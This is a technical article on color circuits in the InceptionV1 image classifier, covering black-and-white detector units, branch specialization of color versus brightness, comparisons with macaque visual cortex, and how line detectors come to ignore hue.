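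The cancellation in the cells is also incomplete. De measured how well the positive and negative parts of each receptive field balance, on a scale where 1 is perfect balance. The median was 0.91 for simple cells and 0.72 for the larger group of double-opponent cells. A value of 0.72 means the weaker part is a little over half as strong as the stronger one. In this respect, the cells resemble the messy filters in InceptionV1's first layer more than the idealized ones whose weights sum to zero.

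Double-opponent cells also resemble the network in how they combine signals. De and Horwitz (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, adjusted the colors on two parts of a cell's receptive field and searched for combinations that produced the same firing rate. If a cell adds weighted signals from the two parts, these combinations lie on a straight line. Many of the 25 double-opponent cells were about as close to linear as the 26 simple cells, and closer than most of the 47 other cells in the experiment. A conv2d0 unit computes a weighted sum by construction. A center-surround unit in conv2d2 can approximate one only if excitation and inhibition balance as in the equation above. Simple cells appear to rely partly on a similar balance, which neuroscientists call push-pull.

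De and Horwitz speculate that double-opponent cells feed complex cells, which would then respond to edges of one orientation, whether the edge is a change in color or in brightness. The contrast-to-center circuit instead discards orientation and keeps hue.

InceptionV1 also differs from biological vision in its hues and the order of its stages. Harris and colleagues note that cells in the early visual system contrast colors according to the sensitivities of the cones, not the extremes of red, green and blue. They add that center-surround cells precede oriented ones in biological vision, and that trained networks rarely show this order unless they have a narrow early layer. InceptionV1 reverses the order for color, with oriented contrast units in the first layer and center-surround units first appearing two layers later.

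## Units that detect the absence of color

The color units of the first three layers all respond to particular hues. In mixed3a, the fourth layer, a unit appears that responds where there is no color. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from color units in the layer before, so it roughly computes

$$\text{NOT}\,(\text{color}_1 \text{ OR } \text{color}_2 \text{ OR } \dots)$$

The circuits researchers call it a black-and-white detector, although by this logic every shade of gray should activate it too.

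### How inhibition detects gray

Written as an equation, the circuit is

$$y=\max\Big(0,\;b-\sum_i w_i\,c_i\Big)$$

where $c_i$ is the output of color unit $i$, $w_i$ is how strongly that unit inhibits the black-and-white unit, and $b$ is whatever activates the unit when no color is present. Suppose $b$ is 1, each $w_i$ is 0.5, and there are only two color units:

| Color unit 1 | Color unit 2 | Output |
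|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

A true logical NOT-OR would be fully on in the first row and off in all the others. This unit's response instead weakens gradually as color increases, so it would still respond fairly strongly to a slightly yellowed photograph. One strong color reduces the response as much as two moderate ones. The hue therefore can't be determined from the output, even though each of the unit's inputs responds most to a particular hue.

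Inhibition alone can't activate a unit, so something has to supply $b$. The circuits researchers don't say what it is. It could be the constant that training sets for every unit, or excitation from units that respond to brightness patterns, because many small positive weights could add up even if nearly all the large ones are negative. Testing a blank gray image would help tell these possibilities apart. If $b$ is the constant, the blank image would activate the unit as strongly as a gray photograph of a zebra. If brightness edges supply the excitation, only the photograph would activate it.

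### Why the unit needs earlier color units

A pixel is colorless if its red, green and blue values are equal, and no single weighted sum can detect that. Let $p$ be a gray pixel and $d$ a shift toward some hue, so that $-d$ is an equal shift toward the complementary hue. Any weighted sum $f$, with or without a constant, satisfies

$$f(p+d)+f(p-d)=2f(p)$$

If a shift toward red lowers a conv2d0 unit's weighted sum of its inputs by 0.3, an equal shift toward cyan raises it by 0.3. The unit therefore can't respond strongly to gray and more weakly to every hue.

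Rectification between layers removes this limit. Let $s$ be a color signal that is positive for red and negative for cyan. A red unit outputs $\max(0,s)$ and a cyan unit outputs $\max(0,-s)$. If both inhibit a later unit with the same strength, that unit receives

$$b-w\max(0,s)-w\max(0,-s)=b-w\,|s|$$

which is largest when $s$ is zero. In the center-surround circuit, opposite color units can have weights of opposite sign, which recovers $s$ itself. Here both weights are negative, and what remains is the strength of the color without its direction.

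Red and cyan units alone would not respond to hues 90 degrees from both, but six units spaced 60 degrees apart cover the whole color wheel. If their tuning follows the cosine, as it did for the simplified filters, their responses to a color of strength 1 add up to 2 at the six preferred hues and 1.73 halfway between them. The inhibition would then be nearly the same for every hue, varying by about 13%.

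This arithmetic explains why the unit can't be in the first layer, but not why it first appears in the fourth, since the second layer already receives rectified color signals and could subtract them. One possible reason is that units in the second layer respond to too small an area. The field of view of a unit in conv2d1 is at most 11 pixels wide, and a patch that small in a photograph is often nearly gray by chance. A unit in mixed3a can respond to an area up to 59 pixels wide, where a lack of color is better evidence about the object or the photograph.

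### The difference from a brightness edge filter

Brightness edge filters also respond to black-and-white patterns, but they largely ignore color, while any hue can switch the black-and-white unit off.

A simplified example of a black-and-white unit uses the simplified conv2d0 filters. It has one brightness filter and six color filters, one for each fully saturated hue, and they all compare the left half of a window with the right half. The unit subtracts half of the six color filters' total output from 1. The example leaves out the layers between conv2d0 and the unit.

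| Left half | Right half | Brightness filter | Total of six color filters | Black-and-white unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| middle gray | middle gray | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| very pale yellow (1, 1, 0.8) | black | 0.93 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| yellow | black | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| red | green | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| red | red | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The brightness filter gives two thirds of its full response to yellow beside black, but the black-and-white unit does not respond. Plain gray activates the black-and-white unit but not the brightness filter.

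The last row shows a flaw in the sketch. Ideal color contrast filters do not respond to a uniform color, so a black-and-white unit that depends on them alone would respond to a plain red wall as if it were gray. The real unit may do better because color filters in InceptionV1 are messy, and one whose two halves don't quite cancel will respond slightly to a uniform color. An area 59 pixels wide also often contains a colored edge. Testing the unit on images of a single saturated color would show how far it avoids the mistake, but the circuits researchers do not report such a test.

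### Comparing a color with no color

Up to conv2d2, color contrast units compare a hue with a nearly complementary one, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many color units compare a color with the absence of color. Olah and colleagues trace how the network builds these black-and-white versus color units. The circuit starts from two signals, a generic color factor and a black-and-white factor. Each is a weighted combination of units that stays mostly the same when the image rotates. The color factor excites a black-and-white versus color unit from one side, and the black-and-white factor from the other. Rotated versions of this arrangement produce the other units in the family.

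This solves a problem that the early color filters leave open, since the output of a red-cyan filter can't show whether one side is colorless. To see how the new units can, let $C$ be the amount of color on one side, measured as the difference between its highest and lowest channel, and let $N=1-C$ be the absence of color. A unit for color on the left and no color on the right could compute

$$y=\max(0,\;C_{\text{left}}+N_{\text{right}}-1)$$

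| Left half | Right half | Red-cyan filter | Color versus black-and-white unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | gray | 1 | 1 |
| blue | gray | 0 | 1 |
| pale red | pale cyan | 1 | 0 |
| red | cyan | 2 | 0 |
| gray | red | 0 | 0 |

The new unit responds equally to red beside gray and blue beside gray. Its response indicates where the colored area meets the colorless one and which side is colored, but not the hue.

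In this idealized form, the sum simplifies to $C_{\text{left}}-C_{\text{right}}$. The color factor could compute this alone by exciting from the left and inhibiting from the right. The trained circuit also has a black-and-white factor, which suggests that this factor contributes something else. For example, if brightness patterns help drive the black-and-white factor, the unit would respond more to a color beside a gray texture than to a color beside a blank area. Olah and colleagues do not discuss this.

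It is also unclear where the black-and-white factor comes from. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that mixed3a has nine black-and-white versus color units, all in its branch with 5×5 filters. Units in the same layer don't feed each other, so these nine can't get the factor from mixed3a's black-and-white unit. It has to come from conv2d2, which has no black-and-white family.

The branch itself may supply the missing step. Its 5×5 filters receive conv2d2's signals through 16 rectified channels, and one of those channels could compute a NOT-OR by subtracting color signals from a constant. The usual diagrams would not show this because they leave out the rectification. This is a guess, but it is easy to check. If it is right, at least one of the 16 channels should respond more to gray than to any color.

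### Colorless centers and colored surrounds

One major use of the black-and-white versus color units is building center-surround units. Some of these have a colorless center and a colored surround, and others have the reverse. The wiring resembles the contrast-to-center circuit for green and purple. The border units are arranged with their colorless halves facing inward for a colorless center and their colored halves facing inward for a colored one.

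The two factors hardly depend on the image's rotation. The border units formed in the first step do depend on it, but the center-surround units formed in the second step do not. Olah and colleagues describe the second step as using the border units only partially. Other units can still use the border units to detect where a colored area ends.

The green-and-purple sketch could not detect a green spot on gray without also responding to the ends of stripes. A unit with a colored center and a colorless surround would respond fully to that spot, but just as much to a red or blue one. To represent a green spot on gray, the network could combine this unit with one that prefers green. The circuit's generic color factor implies that these units respond similarly to different hues, though Olah and colleagues do not report testing them on spots of different colors.

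### What the units respond to in practice

The weights are the main evidence for the NOT-OR account, but one optimized image also supports it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on images that activate units of the same network, includes an image optimized to activate both a black-and-white unit and a unit that prefers mosaics. The result was a black-and-white mosaic, as one would expect if the black-and-white unit responds to any colorless pattern. However, a single synthetic image can't show how the unit behaves on photographs.

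A direct test would compare color photographs with gray copies of them. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for VGG-19, another image classifier. For each unit they calculated

$$\text{color sensitivity}=\text{mean response to color images}-\text{mean response to gray copies}$$

A black-and-white unit should have a clearly negative value. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, most units were near zero, but the values ranged from roughly −2 to 1.5, so some units responded considerably more to the gray copies. Engilberge and colleagues classified units by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and did not examine the negative ones separately. A unit could also have a negative value for other reasons, for example if it detects gray metal and many gray copies look metallic. The result makes it plausible that other networks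 contain units that color suppresses, but it doesn't identify a NOT-OR circuit.

### Recognizing grayscale photographs

The circuits researchers suggest that black-and-white units could help the network detect grayscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. They point to a unit that detects black-and-white portraits.

If the categories do differ in this way, detecting grayscale photographs could help the model classify images. Suppose 10% of the photographs in one category are grayscale, compared with 1% in the others. Finding that a photograph is grayscale then multiplies the odds of that category by 10, while finding that it is in color multiplies them by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Training could therefore preserve a signal that is useful for few photographs, because it is very informative about those few.

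A unit in mixed3a can't detect a grayscale photograph by itself. At each of 28 by 28 positions, it responds to a limited area of the image, and a color photograph can also contain large gray areas, such as the road in a street scene. To detect a grayscale photograph, a later unit would have to combine many positions and respond only if color is missing from nearly all of them.

No published experiment appears to test the suggestion in InceptionV1. The closest test is in another network, ResNet-18. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) studied how classifiers learn misleading correlations by creating one between color and category in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They converted 95% of the training images to grayscale in five categories and 5% in the other five. A ResNet-18 trained on this set reached 89.0% accuracy on color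 test images, while one trained entirely on grayscale images reached 93.0% on the same test images.

The classifier trained on the mixed set did worse because it used color to predict the category. When every test image was in color, it mostly predicted the five categories that had been in color during training. So a classifier does learn to use a link between grayscale and category if the link is strong enough. But a 95-to-5 split is extreme, so this result doesn't show whether the much weaker correlations likely in ImageNet would have the same effect.

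Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on color images only, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal features to distinguish color images from grayscale ones. The linear classifier was 82% accurate, compared with 99.0% when it used features from the classifier trained on the skewed set. The 82% result weakens the case that InceptionV1's black-and-white units come from grayscale photographs in its training set. A network can represent the difference between color and gray without training on any grayscale photographs, probably because gray images leave its color features inactive. A linear classifier that gives those features negative weights does much the same as the NOT-OR circuit. But the linear classifier combines many features, and something more might be needed for a network to devote a whole unit to the absence of color.

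Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the distinction between color and grayscale from the classifier trained on the skewed set, by penalizing it whenever a second classifier could tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell from 88.5% to about 84%. They conclude that the distinction is tied to features the network needs to recognize objects.

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, tested GoogLeNet on grayscale copies of ImageNet's validation photographs. Precision, the share of the images assigned to a group that actually belong to it, dropped most for food, by 67% for dishes, 60% for fruits and 43% for vegetables. The network mostly mistook the food for things such as tableware, cookware, containers, fungi and fish.

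Removing the color from a photograph of a strawberry silences the units that respond to red and activates the black-and-white units. The first effect is enough to explain why the network no longer recognizes fruit. The second may have shifted some classifications toward tableware and cookware, which are often white or metallic, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

To test whether the network's errors on gray copies of images come from the missing hues or from the black-and-white units, researchers could set those units to zero while the network classifies the copies. If the errors stay the same, the missing hues caused them. To test whether the units formed because of grayscale photographs in ImageNet, researchers would first have to count those photographs in each category, and then retrain the network without them. If the units still formed, they would more likely come from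 gray objects, such as zebras and saucepans, or from the borders between colored and colorless areas.

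## Whether color and brightness run in separate pathways

Color and brightness would run in separate pathways if units of each kind connected mainly to units of the same kind in the next layer. That is a stronger condition than having both kinds of unit, as InceptionV1's first layer clearly does. One measure is the share of the total connection strength between two layers that joins like with like:

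$$S=\frac{\text{absolute weight between units of the same kind}}{\text{absolute weight between all units}}$$

If S is 1, no connections run between the two kinds of unit. The value of S for random connections depends on how common each kind is. If color units make up half of both layers, it is 0.5, but if they make up a quarter of both, it is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A network with no separate pathways could therefore have an S of 0.62.

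A connection between the color and brightness pathways doesn't always mix the two kinds of information. For example, when a conv2d1 unit subtracts a brightness signal from the output of an imperfect color filter, the result is a purer color signal.

### AlexNet's two halves

The oldest evidence for separate pathways comes from AlexNet, a variant of which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split the network across two graphics processors because it was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one. Each processor held half of the units, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. The first layer has 96 units with 11×11 filters, 48 on each processor. Each of the 256 units in the second layer receives input only from the 48 on its own processor, and the third layer is the first to combine both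 halves.

After training, one half of the first layer consisted of black-and-white edge filters and the other half of low-frequency color detectors, which respond to gradual changes across the window rather than fine stripes. *Branch Specialization* uses feature visualization to show that this division continues in the second layer. Later layers have only dozens of small clusters of similar units, which are hard to distinguish from noise, even though the fourth and fifth layers also connect only within one processor.

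The same split appears each time researchers retrain AlexNet, in other architectures whose first few layers are divided in two, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Voss and colleagues do not say how many networks they trained. AlexNet's halves have the same number and size of filters, so a difference in architecture can't explain why one half specializes in color. But AlexNet's first two layers are divided by design, so the experiments show which division training tends to produce, but not whether an undivided network would separate color from brightness.

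Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. The early part of a branch develops features that its later part can use, and the later part comes to depend on what the early part provides. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, work out some of the mathematics for a simpler network, whose output $f$ is the sum of the outputs $v_k$ of identical branches. The gradient of the error $L$ for a weight $w_k$ in branch $k$ is then

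$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\cdot\frac{dL}{df}$$

The second factor is the same for every branch. It falls to zero once the whole network classifies an example correctly, no matter which branch was responsible, so training then doesn't push the other branches to learn the same thing. In a network of 16 small branches that classified tiny photographs, some branches specialized in particular categories and others contributed almost nothing.

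A small calculation shows how one branch can take over. Suppose two branches can both learn to detect a color, and their outputs should add up to 1. Each branch's output is the product of three weights, which all start at 0.10 in the first branch and 0.08 in the second, so the first output starts about twice as large as the second. After gradient descent in small steps on the squared error, the first branch produces about 98% of the total output. Each weight grows in proportion to the product of the other two weights in its branch, so the stronger branch grows faster.

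This explains why branches specialize, but not why they would separate color from brightness. Brokman and Gilboa do not study color.

### The weights of an undivided network

One possible reason is that the second layer uses color and brightness units separately even without branches, and branches only make this visible. Voss and colleagues tested this on the first two layers of the TF-Slim version of InceptionV1, which have no branches. The second layer has 1×1 filters, so each connection has a single weight. They arranged the absolute values of these weights in a matrix $|W|$, with a row for each first-layer unit and a column for each second-layer unit. With absolute values, strong inhibition counts as a strong connection.

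They then applied a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, from the largest to the smallest:

$$|W|=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{T}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{T}+\dots$$

Each pattern has a score for every first-layer unit ($u$), a score for every second-layer unit ($v$), and a size ($\sigma$). Units with similar scores tend to have similar connections.

For example, take two brightness units and two color units in each layer, with weights of 0.8 between units of the same kind and 0.2 between units of different kinds. Subtracting the average weight of 0.5 leaves

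$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.3&-0.3&-0.3\\0.3&0.3&-0.3&-0.3\\-0.3&-0.3&0.3&0.3\\-0.3&-0.3&0.3&0.3\end{pmatrix}=1.2\,u\,v^{T},\qquad u=v=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)^{T}$$

A single pattern describes the whole matrix, with positive scores for brightness units and negative scores for color units.

In InceptionV1, the largest pattern appears to separate color units from black-and-white ones, and the next largest appears to separate units by frequency. The published diagram labels these patterns "color" and "frequency", both with question marks. Color is also the largest pattern in a version of the network trained on Places365.

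The scores do not measure the strength of the separation. If the weights in the example were 0.55 and 0.45, the scores would be the same, but $\sigma$ would be 0.2 instead of 1.2 and S would be 0.55, barely above chance. Voss and colleagues do not report how much of the weight crosses between the two kinds.

The result also depends on whether the analysis subtracted an average first. In a matrix without negative numbers, the scores in the largest pattern can all have the same sign, and they mostly reflect how strongly each unit connects overall. Without the subtraction, the largest pattern in the example would give all the units equal scores, and the color-brightness pattern would come second. In a real network, color units could then score differently from brightness units only because their weights are larger or smaller, even if units didn't connect more strongly to their own kind. The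 article's credits call the method "weight PCA", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts averages, so the analysis probably did too. Computing S and comparing it with the values for shuffled weights would settle the question.

Another complication is that color and frequency go together. AlexNet's color detectors respond to gradual changes and its edge filters to finer ones, so a pattern that looks like color could partly reflect frequency. A follow-up experiment helps here. Since frequency was the next largest pattern, Voss and colleagues predicted that a network with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well. They built a small ImageNet classifier with its first layer split into four branches and the rest roughly like InceptionV1. Its branches specialized as follows:

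| Branch | Color or brightness | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | black and white | high |
| 2 | mostly black and white | middle |
| 3 | color | middle |
| 4 | color | low |

Branches 2 and 3 have similar frequencies but differ in color, so frequency alone can't explain the division. Still, no branch combines color with high frequency or black and white with low frequency, so color and frequency remain linked. The test result is better evidence than the decomposition alone because the prediction came first, though it comes from a single model.

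The visual cortex has a similar arrangement. In V2, the area after V1, one type of stripe is sensitive to orientation or brightness and another contains color-selective cells. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes find it striking that the networks specialize without branch-specific rules. They write that many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They add that specialization seems to emerge even without branches, but the evidence for this comes from the weight decomposition and is weaker than the evidence from the experiments with divided networks.

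### Nine units in one branch of mixed3a

InceptionV1 has branches of its own from mixed3a on, and the nine black-and-white versus color units of that layer are all in its 5×5 branch. The branch has only 32 of the layer's 256 units, so random placement would put only about one of the nine there on average. The chance of all nine landing there is

$$\frac{\binom{32}{9}}{\binom{256}{9}}=\frac{32}{256}\cdot\frac{31}{255}\cdots\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

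or about 2.5 in a billion. Voss and colleagues put it at less than 1 in 100 million.

The researchers noticed the pattern before they calculated its probability. They credit the discovery to an early version of Microscope, a tool that made it easy to browse the units of a layer. Looking through many families and branches makes it more likely that a coincidence will turn up. But even with a thousand combinations, the chance of finding one this extreme would be at most 2.5 in a million, so the search alone does not explain the pattern.

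A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the nine units as independent. They are rotated versions of the same detector and need similar inputs. If one of the branch's 16 intermediate channels carries a general color signal, all nine units can use it, while a unit in another branch would need a separate copy. If the nine units had to stay together for this reason, they would count as a single random placement, with a 32 in 256 (1 in 8) chance of landing in the 5×5 branch. The tiny probability therefore shows that these units belong together, but it is much weaker evidence that the branch attracts color in particular.

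The branches also differ in filter size. Only the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, with 160 units between them, can compare two sides of a window; the 1×1 and pooling branches can't. If nine units were placed at random among these 160, the chance that all nine would be among the 32 with 5×5 filters is about 1 in 5 million. That is still very small, but 5×5 filters may suit these units better, because they can compare areas twice as far apart as 3×3 filters can.

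Voss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond by comparing mixed3a with the next layer, mixed3b, which works at the same scale and has fairly similar features. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b specializes in curves. It has 96 of the layer's 480 units but contains all 30 of the units related to curves, including circles, spirals and S-shapes. They estimate the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. They ask why, if only filter size mattered, the 5×5 branch has no curve units in mixed3a and no color units in mixed3b.

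This answer is only partly convincing. Mixed3b also has black-and-white versus color units, which must be in branches with smaller filters, so large filters can't be essential in that layer. But mixed3b receives the output of such units in mixed3a, and a large filter may be needed to build the comparison but not to pass it on. A stricter test would retrain the network with the same filter size in the 3×3 and 5×5 branches and check whether the nine units still end up together.

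The 5×5 branch of mixed3a looks more like a place where one layer builds a certain kind of unit than part of a longer color pathway. Every branch of mixed3b can use all 256 units of mixed3a. If color ran through the 5×5 branches from layer to layer, the 5×5 branch of mixed3b would contain color units, but it has curves and a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors.

### Units and features that mix the two

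Some units do not belong to either pathway, such as unit 44 of conv2d1, which responds to both color and brightness. The sparse autoencoder that Gorton used to separate its features approximates the activity $x$ of all the units at one position as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a combination of units that represents one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Several features can include the same unit, as superposition implies.

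Superposition makes it harder to judge pathways from the weights between units. Suppose unit A outputs $b_1+c_1$, the sum of a brightness signal and a color signal, while unit B outputs only $c_1$. A later unit with weights of +1 and −1 receives

$$(b_1+c_1)-c_1=b_1$$

which is pure brightness, although half of its absolute weight comes from a color unit. S would then count mixing where there is none. Features could be more separate than units, and the analysis of $|W|$, which uses units, could miss this.

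Superposition does the least harm when the features that share a unit rarely occur together. Objects often differ from their backgrounds in both color and brightness, so color contrasts and brightness gradients would coincide more often than if they were independent. If they were independent and each occurred at 5% of positions, they would coincide at only 0.25%. Training would therefore favor keeping most color and brightness units separate, and units such as 44 would be exceptions.

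The features that an autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. One unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Gorton's autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. Whether a feature that combines color and brightness splits or persists might also depend on the penalty, so the decomposition of unit 44 would be more convincing if it appeared at several penalty strengths.

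Many features also seem to be spread over several branches. Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay in the branch with the best filter size. In a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, the share of a feature that belongs to the 5×5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The 5×5 branch contains every curve-related unit that the circuits researchers identified, but even the most concentrated feature lies partly outside it.

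The nine color units of mixed3a might also look less isolated if researchers analyzed them as features. Gorton does not report a whole-layer analysis of mixed3a or say where the color features of mixed3b are.

In a different trained network, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found color "strongly entangled at all levels". It used an index of how strongly each unit's response depends on color. By this index, 40% of the units in the first layer and about 20% in deeper layers are color-selective. But the index doesn't measure how units connect, so the figures could be the same even if the color-selective units in each layer formed a completely separate pathway.

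### Color in the later branches

Bozoukov looked for specialization in the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that allow exactly 32 features to be active at a time. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on a whole layer, so it could find features that span several branches. In mixed4d, the ninth layer, much of the representation of color features is in the 1×1 branch. Features for animal parts have about 40% to 60% of their representation in the 5×5 branch.

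In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch specialized in color, so color did not stay with one filter size. This doesn't fit well with Bozoukov's broader suggestion that similar features appear in branches of the same filter size in successive layers. The filter sizes may differ because the mixed3a units compare two areas, which requires a larger filter, while a feature that only registers a color can take its input from a single position.

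Bozoukov also traces a circuit through three layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All these features draw more on the 5×5 branch than on any other. Bozoukov does not report a similar chain for color, which would be direct evidence of a pathway. The examples also don't cover every feature. The autoencoders were trained on only the ten positions with the strongest overall activity in each image, which mostly leaves out backgrounds, so a feature for blue sky or green grass could be easy to miss.

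### Hue as a continuous variable

Both units and autoencoder features may be too small to show how the network organizes color. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. The strength of a block's activity shows whether something is present, and its position within the block shows which variant it is.

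Fel and colleagues tested this on the curve detectors of InceptionV1. A single block responded to curves of all orientations, whereas individual units and the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder each cover a narrow range. On this account, the curve units are pieces of one continuous variable. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variation in the block's activity followed a pattern that repeats once per turn, 18% a pattern that repeats twice, and 12% a pattern that repeats three times. When they replaced everything except the once-per-turn pattern with noise, the other two patterns fell to about 0.04% each, so those two are not artifacts of the method.

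Fel and colleagues did not test hue, although it is also circular and so an obvious candidate for the same treatment. In InceptionV1 they studied only the orientation of curves, and the word "hue" in their paper refers to the colors of their plots.

A similar experiment could show the color center-surround units a spot that changes gradually through all hues. If their tuning follows a rectified cosine, as in the simplified examples, about 84% of the variation should repeat once per turn of the color wheel and 15% twice. A single block that covered all the hues would suggest the family represents one continuous variable. If that variable is separate from brightness, the position within the block should depend only on the hue, even when the spot is made lighter or darker.

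## How line and boundary detectors come to ignore hue

A network can form a unit that responds to a pattern in any hue by adding the outputs of units that each respond to the pattern in one hue. The sum is large when any of those units is active. The circuits researchers call this a union over cases. The simplest example in InceptionV1 involves brightness instead of color.

### Adding filters of opposite sign

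Take a brightness edge filter in conv2d0 that responds when the lighter side of an edge is on the left, and its partner with the opposite weights. If $x$ is the weighted sum of the first filter, the partner's is $-x$. A complex Gabor unit in conv2d1 has positive weights from both, and if these are equal it computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$$

For white beside black, $x$ is 1 and the two filters output 1 and 0. For black beside white, $x$ is −1 and they output 0 and 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, so it no longer depends on which side is lighter. It still measures the edge's strength, because an edge with half the contrast gives 0.5.

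Without rectification, the two outputs would cancel. Subtracting one from the other, as in the center-surround circuit, would instead recover $x$ with its sign.

A single pair of filters doesn't make the response independent of an edge's exact position. If the image contains parallel stripes, $x$ follows a cosine as the stripes move, so $|x|$ drops to zero after a quarter of a cycle. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, responds most strongly just there. Together they give

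$$|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the position of the stripes, known as their phase. This total varies between 1 and 1.41. Neuroscientists have two standard models of complex cells, the cells in the visual cortex with the same tolerance. The energy model squares the outputs of the two filters before adding them, and $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi$ is exactly 1 for every phase. Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered these cells in cats, proposed that a complex cell adds up simple cells with many different phases. That is closer to the arrangement in conv2d1, where max-pooling provides some further tolerance.

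Ordinary feature visualization can miss this kind of invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, using a model cell of the type Hubel and Wiesel described. The cell responded at more than 80% of its maximum for every phase, yet four of six visualization runs produced the same striped patch, the one with the slightly higher peak response.

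### Adding contrast units of every hue

Hue has more than two cases, but the same method works. Take six color contrast units that all respond to a horizontal border and whose preferred hues are 60 degrees apart. If the hue of a color change is $\theta$, and each unit's response follows a rectified cosine, their sum is

$$S(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta-60^\circ k)\big)$$

At most three of the units respond at a time. If $\theta$ lies within 30 degrees of a preferred hue, and $\delta$ is the distance from it, the sum becomes

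$$\cos\delta+\cos(60^\circ-\delta)+\cos(60^\circ+\delta)=2\cos\delta$$

This total is 2 at the preferred hue and 1.73 at 30 degrees, where the next unit's range begins. The same near-constant total inhibits the black-and-white unit in the earlier example, but here it excites the later unit.

How even the total is depends on how many hues the sum includes and how they are spaced:

| Preferred hues in the sum | Lowest total | Highest total |
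|---|---|---|
| two, 180° apart | 0 | 1 |
| three, 120° apart | 0.87 | 1 |
| four, 90° apart | 1 | 1.41 |
| six, 60° apart | 1.73 | 2 |

Adding the responses of filters for two opposite hues gives the $|x|$ of the complex Gabor unit, which is zero for color changes 90 degrees from both hues. With three hues, the total is as even as with six, and its lowest value is 13% below its highest. A network can therefore remove most of the dependence on hue with only a few color filters.

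Like the complex Gabor unit, the sum preserves the strength of the change. Red beside cyan and yellow beside blue both give 2 at full strength and 1 at half strength. A later unit that receives only this total responds the same way to both pairs when they are of equal strength. It also responds the same way to a full-strength change at a hue halfway between two preferred ones and a slightly weaker change at a preferred hue.

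The calculation assumes equal weights. If the weight from the red unit were half the others, the total would range from 1.30 to 2, and the later unit would respond less to reddish changes than to other changes. Training doesn't force the weights to be equal, so how far a real unit ignores hue has to be measured.

### The contrast-to-line circuit

Olah and colleagues found this kind of sum in the connections from color contrast units to line detectors. Line detectors first appear in conv2d2, where they make up about a quarter of the units. They respond more strongly to a single long line than to the repeated bands that suit a Gabor filter. Contrast units of all hues with horizontal borders excite a horizontal line detector, and contrast units with vertical borders inhibit it. The two groups switch roles for a vertical line detector.

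In the idealized set of 24 contrast units, with six hues and eight orientations, six have horizontal borders: red above cyan, yellow above blue, green above magenta, and the same three pairs upside down. These six excite the horizontal line detector, while the six with vertical borders inhibit it. Turning a contrast unit upside down replaces its hues with their complements, so a sum over all hues also ignores which color is on top.

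The following sketch shows the effect of the two groups:

$$y=\max\Big(0,\;L+\tfrac12A-\tfrac12P\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the evidence for a horizontal line from brightness alone, $A$ is the total output of the six contrast units that respond to a color change across the line, and $P$ is the total for changes in the perpendicular direction. The numbers are illustrative. Those for the tilted border are based on the earlier assumption that a contrast unit's output halves when the border is 45 degrees from its preferred angle.

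| Pattern | $L$ | $A$ | $P$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark horizontal line on gray | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red above cyan, equally bright | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yellow above blue, equally bright | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| dark line with red above and cyan below | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| red-cyan border tilted by 45° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red to the left of cyan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fine speckle of red and cyan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
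| dark horizontal line across a vertical red-cyan border | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

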